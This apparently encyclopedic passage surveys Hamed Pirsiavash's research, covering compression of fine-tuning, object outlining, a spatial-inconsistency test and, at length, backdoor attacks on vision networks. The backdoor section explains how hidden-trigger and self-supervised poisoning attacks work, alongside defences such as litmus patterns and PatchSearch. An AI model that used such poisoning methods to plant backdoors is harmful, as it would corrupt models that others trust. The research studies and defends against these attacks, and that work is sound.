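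On the largest LLaMA-2, with 70 billion weights, NOLA used 0.57 million numbers and LoRA used 12.94 million. The error on held-out examples of the fine-tuning data fell from 1.53 to 0.90 with NOLA and to 0.92 with LoRA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, NOLA scored 69.4% and LoRA 69.5%. These scores are weaker evidence because the model scored 68.9% without fine-tuning, so the exam could hardly have shown a difference between the two methods.

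NOLA saves storage but needs extra computation. In *MCNC*, Thrash, Abbasi and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA-2 7B processed 3.1 examples per second with NOLA and 7.1 with LoRA when the program rebuilt the tables as it ran. A program can avoid this extra computation by adding the change to the model's weights beforehand, but then it cannot handle requests for many different versions of the model in one batch.

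Their own method, MCNC, came from Kolouri's group together with Pirsiavash's and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Imagine a ball whose surface represents every direction in which the weights could change. PRANC can reach only a flat slice through the ball. MCNC winds a long string around it, so that some part of the string passes near almost any point. One number gives a position along the string, and another gives how far to move the weights in that direction:

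new weights = starting weights + β · φ(α)

The function φ, which does the winding, is a small network with fixed random weights and sine functions in its layers. One position number is not enough for more weights. In the language-model tests, MCNC split LoRA's tables into chunks of 5,000 weights and stored each chunk as five position numbers and one distance.

With about as many stored numbers as NOLA, MCNC did equally well on LLaMA-2 7B and processed 6.2 examples per second. The difference in accuracy was larger when the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 and stored it at about 1% of its size:

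| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network | 82.1% |
| PRANC | 61.1% |
| NOLA | 64.7% |
| MCNC, with LoRA's thin tables | 71.7% |

Without the thin tables, which NOLA also uses, MCNC scored 63.4%. MCNC is not always the best choice for milder compression either. On a small vision transformer cut to half its original size, deleting the least important weights scored 81.6% and MCNC scored 80.0%, but at a tenth of the original size MCNC led by 72.9% to 67.2%.

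LoRA is still the most prominent method of its kind, according to *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), but researchers are still looking for smaller ones. *Decompose, Mix, Adapt* (2026) includes tests in which fine-tuning adjusts about 0.004% as many numbers as the language model has weights, though NOLA had already gone below 0.001% on LLaMA-2 7B. *Hierarchical Low-Rank Reparameterization for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another way to shrink LoRA's tables without making them thinner.

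### Separating objects and spotting impossible ones

Some of Pirsiavash's recent work starts from large models that other people have trained. In *gen2seg*, Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash (2025) adapted image generators to outline every object in a picture without naming them. A generator that can draw a convincing horse and cart presumably has some information about the boundary between them.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2, which makes pictures from text, to repaint an image so that each object has its own flat colour. The loss falls when an object's pixels move closer to their average colour, when pixels outside the object move away from that colour, and when the average colours of different objects move apart. Training does not compare the output with one correct answer, because an object can be any colour that no other object shares. To outline an object, a user clicks on it and the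 program selects the pixels with a similar colour.

The fine-tuning images were computer-rendered, with outlines only of indoor furnishings and cars. The model could still outline people, animals and objects in paintings. Stable Diffusion's original training images included many people and animals, but not their outlines. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash compared the model with SAM, Meta's general-purpose outlining model, which was trained on 1.1 billion outlines. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much the predicted and true outlines overlap after one click.

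| Test images | SAM | gen2seg |
|---|---|---|
| Large objects in photographs | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| Medium objects | 59.5 | 38.8 |
| Small objects | 56.9 | 8.5 |
| Paintings | 50.2 | 48.2 |
| X-rays of luggage | 44.2 | 30.9 |
| Fine, intricate structures | 16.8 | 51.4 |

The model is poor at small objects, probably in part because it worked with lower-resolution images than SAM.

To test whether learning to generate images was what helped, the researchers fine-tuned two networks of similar size in the same way. One had learned to fill in missing parts of ImageNet photographs. The other, DINO, had learned to match altered copies of an image, as in the 2020 recipe. On large objects, the first network scored 44.6 and DINO scored 35.0. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash suspect that matching altered copies teaches a network to ignore changes in position and shape, information it needs to draw outlines. The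 comparison is imperfect because DINO needed an extra component to produce pictures. DINO also beat SAM on fine structures, by 27.4 to 16.8, so learning to generate images cannot explain all of gen2seg's lead there.

The 2026 test of spatial inconsistencies, in which GPT-5 did far worse than people, uses the same collection of rendered rooms. Its impossible objects are cut and pasted into the pictures, which leaves traces that a model could use to find them without understanding the room. To check for this, Khangaonkar and colleagues cut out objects and pasted the same view back in, which left traces without making anything impossible. GPT-5 picked the pasted object 15.1% of the time, compared with 13.7% when the picture was untouched, so the traces hardly helped.

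This check also shows that the random-guessing score of 7.9% is too low a baseline, because models tended to pick the chosen objects even when nothing was wrong with them. The inconsistency itself raised GPT-5's score by about 20 points, to 34%, but raised the score of Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open model, by only 4 points, to 24.7%.

GPT-5 scored 45.4% on distant objects and 27.3% on close ones, while people scored between 83% and 88% at every distance. The models often failed on the same pairs but rarely chose the same wrong object, and a weighted vote among all of them scored only 35.0%.

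## Backdoor attacks, defences and his stated concerns

Anyone who supplies the training images or pretrained networks that other people build on could plant a backdoor in them. In four papers between 2019 and 2023, Pirsiavash and his co-authors studied how well an attacker can hide a backdoor and how a user might find or remove it.

### Hiding the trigger

BadNets, a well-known backdoor attack from 2017, is easy to spot. The attacker pastes a trigger, such as a coloured square, onto pictures of, for example, slot machines and labels them as terriers. A network trained on these pictures learns to classify images with the trigger as terriers, but anyone who looks through the pictures labelled as terriers will notice the slot machines.

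In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) investigated whether an attack could work with correct labels and no visible trigger. Their poisoned images look like ordinary terriers and are labelled "terrier". Pixel changes too small for a person to notice make the network's representation of each image resemble that of a slot machine with the trigger on it.

This works because fine-tuning often retrains only the last layer, which receives the representation rather than the picture. In this simplified example with invented numbers, the representation has two features. One is higher for terriers than for slot machines, and the other responds to the trigger. The last layer adds up the weighted features, as in linear evaluation, and outputs "terrier" if the total is above zero.

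| Image | Terrier feature | Trigger feature | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score with weights 1 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terrier | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary slot machine | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Poisoned terrier | −3 | 4 | −3 | 3 |
| Slot machine with trigger | −3 | 4 | −3 | 3 |

The first pair of weights misclassifies the poisoned terriers, so training moves towards the second pair, which classifies every training image correctly. The training data contains no slot machine with a trigger, but the features of such an image match those of the poisoned terriers, so the network now classifies it as a terrier too. Ordinary pictures score the same as before.

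The researchers tested the attack on ten random pairs of ImageNet categories. For each pair, they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones from the target category, then retrained the last layer of AlexNet to tell the two categories apart. The trigger covered less than 2% of the picture and could appear anywhere in it. Accuracy was 98.2% on clean images but 43.7% on images with the trigger. A clean classifier scored 98.7% on images with the trigger, so the drop was not due to the trigger covering the object. BadNets, which uses wrong labels and visible triggers, lowered accuracy only slightly more, to 42.4%.

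The attack was weaker when the trigger had to work on many kinds of image. In a test with 20 categories, the trigger made the model classify images of one chosen category as the target category 69.3% of the time. When it had to work on images of every other category, it succeeded 30.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Saha and colleagues also tried an existing defence that detects images whose representations are unusual for their category. They specified which category contained the poisoned images, which a real user would not know. The defence still found none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 in its best result.

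The attack's main weakness is that it relies on the network's representation staying the same. In a version aimed at an earlier layer, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 50.4% to 64.6% when the victim retrained three layers instead of one.

Training from scratch defeats the hidden-trigger attack almost completely. In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), Souri, Fowl and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and trained three kinds of network on it from random starting weights. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 4.09% of the time on average, while their own attack, which also keeps the trigger out of the training data, succeeded 80.47% of the time. Its poisoned images push the network's weights in roughly the direction that would make the network respond to the trigger, rather than imitating a fixed representation. It was much less reliable when the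 attacker had prepared the images on one kind of network and the victim trained another, succeeding about 30% of the time in the simplest version of that test.

Souri and colleagues also write that the 2020 attack works only on hand-picked pairs of categories. The original results do not support this, since accuracy fell to 42.8% for hand-picked pairs and 43.7% for random ones.

### Checking a model without its training data

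People who download a trained model usually cannot inspect its training images. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) looked for a few test images that would reveal a backdoor in any network of a given type, whatever trigger the backdoor used.

For each experiment they trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks, half of them with backdoors. They used some of these networks to learn the test images, or "patterns", and kept the others for testing. A network with 43 categories of traffic sign gives 43 scores for each pattern, so ten patterns produce 430 numbers. A simple classifier h turns these numbers into a probability that the network has a backdoor. Training reduces

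loss = Σ_n error( h( f_n(z_1), …, f_n(z_M) ), c_n ) + λ · Σ_m roughness(z_m)

where f_n is the nth network, z_1 to z_M are the patterns, and c_n is 1 if the network has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. The roughness term, whose importance λ sets, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Each training step adjusts the weights of h and the pixels of the patterns, but not the networks. If clean and backdoored networks respond similarly to a pattern, training can change the pattern until their responses differ.

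Kolouri and colleagues suggest that the patterns become collages of many trigger-like shapes. A backdoored network has learned to treat its trigger as an important feature of the target category, wherever the trigger appears in the picture, so it is likely to react to a collage that contains something similar.

They measured success by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table compares ten learned patterns with ten images of random noise, for which they trained only the classifier, not the images.

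| Networks trained on | Random noise | Learned patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs (ResNet type) | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs (VGG type) | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 categories | 0.54 | 0.92 |

With five patterns instead of ten, the Tiny-ImageNet score was 0.94. None of the triggers in the test networks had appeared in the networks used for training. The method took about 20 milliseconds to check a traffic-sign network. A version of Neural Cleanse, an earlier method designed to reconstruct the trigger, took about 30 minutes and scored 0.74 on the VGG type.

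The patterns worked less well on triggers of a different size. Patterns learned from triggers 7 pixels wide scored 0.83 on triggers 5 pixels wide, and those learned from 5-pixel triggers scored 0.80 on 7-pixel ones. An attacker with access to the patterns and the classifier could train a backdoored network to pass the test. Kolouri and colleagues found that the outputs of such networks still differed from those of clean ones, so a better classifier might catch them.

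*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DFBScanner, which looks for anomalies in the weights of a network's last layer and does not need to run the network. The last layer computes the final score for each category, and a backdoor has to make the target category score highest. In a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean networks, taking about a millisecond per network. The backdoors included triggers that warp the image or blend into it, while Kolouri and colleagues tested only patches.

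Yu and colleagues cite the litmus patterns but did not include them among the seven methods they compared with DFBScanner, so it is unclear which method would do better on the same networks. Both methods need a collection of clean and backdoored networks to learn from. A newer way for attackers to avoid detection is to weaken a backdoor until it works only occasionally. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, found that this defeated four other detection methods, but they did not test the litmus patterns.

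### Poisoning images that have no labels

The hidden-trigger attack relies on the label "terrier" to connect the trigger with the target category. Self-supervised learning uses no labels, but Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* that an attacker can plant a backdoor without them.

They pasted a visible trigger onto half the pictures of one ImageNet-100 category, about 650 images or 0.5% of the dataset. They trained networks on the whole dataset without labels, then trained a linear classifier on each network with a small set of clean, labelled images. The attacker did not alter the classifier or its labels.

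The test set had 4,950 images from outside the target category. The table shows how many of them the classifier assigned to the target category when they carried the trigger, averaged over ten target categories.

| Training method | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 |
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 |

The group's own method, MSF, was one of the vulnerable methods. The attack did not lower accuracy on clean images for any of the five methods. Its strength varied a lot between targets. With BYOL, false positives ranged from 289 for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks.

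Saha and colleagues think the attack exploits the way BYOL, MSF and MoCo v2 match two altered copies of a photograph. A dog can look different in two crops, but the trigger hardly changes, so detecting the trigger is an easy way to match the copies. If the trigger appears only on pictures of Rottweilers, the network also learns to associate it with Rottweilers. RotNet, which uses the rotation task, and Jigsaw, which puts pieces of a picture in order, do not match copies.

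The attack seems to need the trigger in both copies of a poisoned image, as the researchers' own explanation predicts. They also tested another possible explanation. Cropping sometimes leaves the trigger in only one copy, and training would then pull the representation of a dog with the trigger towards that of a dog without it, which could be how the network learns the association. If so, the attack should have remained strong when the researchers trained MoCo v2 with the trigger in only one copy of each poisoned image, but false reports fell from 461 to 52.

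The results for RotNet and Jigsaw support that explanation less strongly. Their classifiers labelled only about 20% of clean images correctly, compared with about 60% for BYOL, so the networks may have resisted the backdoor partly because they had learned less in general. Their low accuracy also makes them a poor choice as a defence.

The attack can fail when too few images are poisoned. With MoCo v2, poisoning 0.05% of the dataset, or about 65 images, had almost no effect. On the full ImageNet, the researchers poisoned every training picture of a Rottweiler, which was 0.1% of the dataset. The number of images wrongly classified as Rottweilers rose from 52 to 1,013, and the network also mistook many images with the trigger for other breeds of dog.

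As a defence, the researchers used CompRess, the group's distillation method, to train a new student network to copy the backdoored teacher network. The student trains only on clean images, so it has no chance to copy the teacher's reaction to the trigger. They tested this on MoCo v2 networks under a stronger attack that poisoned 1% of the dataset. When the clean images amounted to 25% of the dataset, false reports fell from 1,683 to 38, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5%, accuracy fell to 32.1%, so the defence is least useful to people with little trusted data.

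### Finding the poisoned images

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, developed a defence that needs no trusted data. Their method, PatchSearch, starts by training a network on the suspect images, even though this may give it a backdoor. It then uses the network's reactions to find the trigger, in four steps:

1. It sorts the training images into 1,000 clusters with similar representations. Poisoned images tend to end up together because they share the trigger.
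2. To score an image, it finds the small square that most affects which cluster the image belongs to. It pastes that square onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the same cluster. A square showing a dog's ear should move few of them, while a trigger should move many.
3. To save time, it scores two images from each cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats. This means scoring 2,000 + 1,500 + 1,125 + … ≈ 8,000 images, or about 6% of the dataset.
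4. It uses the 20 most suspicious squares to train a classifier that recognises similar patches, then removes every image that the classifier flags.

The user then trains a new network on the remaining images. In a test on a vision transformer with 1% of the images poisoned, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from about 38% to 63.7%. A network trained only on clean images scored 64.6%. The number of images wrongly classified as the target category fell from 2,536 to 76. PatchSearch removed 99% of the poisoned images, but about 40% of the images it removed were clean. Even so, accuracy on clean images fell only from 70.7% to 70.1%.

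Tejankar and colleagues also compared PatchSearch with the distillation defence on the MoCo v2 networks from 2021:

| Defence | Trusted images needed | Accuracy on clean images | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Distillation | 25% of the dataset | 44.6% | 38 |
| Distillation | 5% of the dataset | 32.1% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | None | 49.4% | 50 |

PatchSearch could not reliably find the poisoned images with this kind of network because the backdoor was too weak, so the researchers used a vision transformer to clean the dataset. A defender may therefore need to train a more vulnerable network just for the search.

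A much simpler defence, pasting random pieces of other photographs into the training images, also worked fairly well. It seems to make a network rely less on any single small patch. On the vision transformer, it cut false reports from 2,536 to 434 and raised accuracy on clean images from 70.7% to 75.5%. Combining it with PatchSearch reduced false reports to 41.

PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture, and newer attacks have shown its limits. In tests reported in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), PatchSearch found only about half the poisoned images. After the defence was applied, the paper's attack still succeeded 61.0% of the time against MoCo v2 and 77.1% against SimSiam, a method similar to BYOL. The 2021 attack on BYOL succeeded about 29% of the time with no defence, although the two experiments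 may have used different settings.

Other older defences have similar problems. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these defences often work against a patch the attacker reuses, but struggle when the trigger changes from image to image or the backdoor comes from a compromised pretrained network.

Pirsiavash also worked on *SlowFormer* (CVPR 2024), in which Navaneet, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues designed a patch that makes energy-saving vision transformers use more computation on any image that contains it. The attack does not require tampering with the training data or the model.

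### His stated concerns

The warnings in these papers mostly concern specific uses of vision models. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash conclude that developers need to fix the weakness described in their paper before using deep learning in critical applications that someone might attack. One of their examples is a small sticker that makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit. The 2021 paper on self-supervised learning gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian.

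In that paper, Saha and colleagues also warn about training on unchecked images from the web. They discuss SEER, a self-supervised model trained on a billion public Instagram images, and write that "we are sure that nobody has inspected" them for signs of tampering. Checking that many images by hand would cost about as much as labelling them, an expense self-supervised learning is meant to avoid. They therefore worry that the demand for larger and more varied datasets could give attackers more opportunities. Their experiments show that such an attack is possible but don't show that anyone has carried one out on a real dataset.

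Web searches turned up no interview or open letter in which Pirsiavash discusses the risks of AI more broadly.
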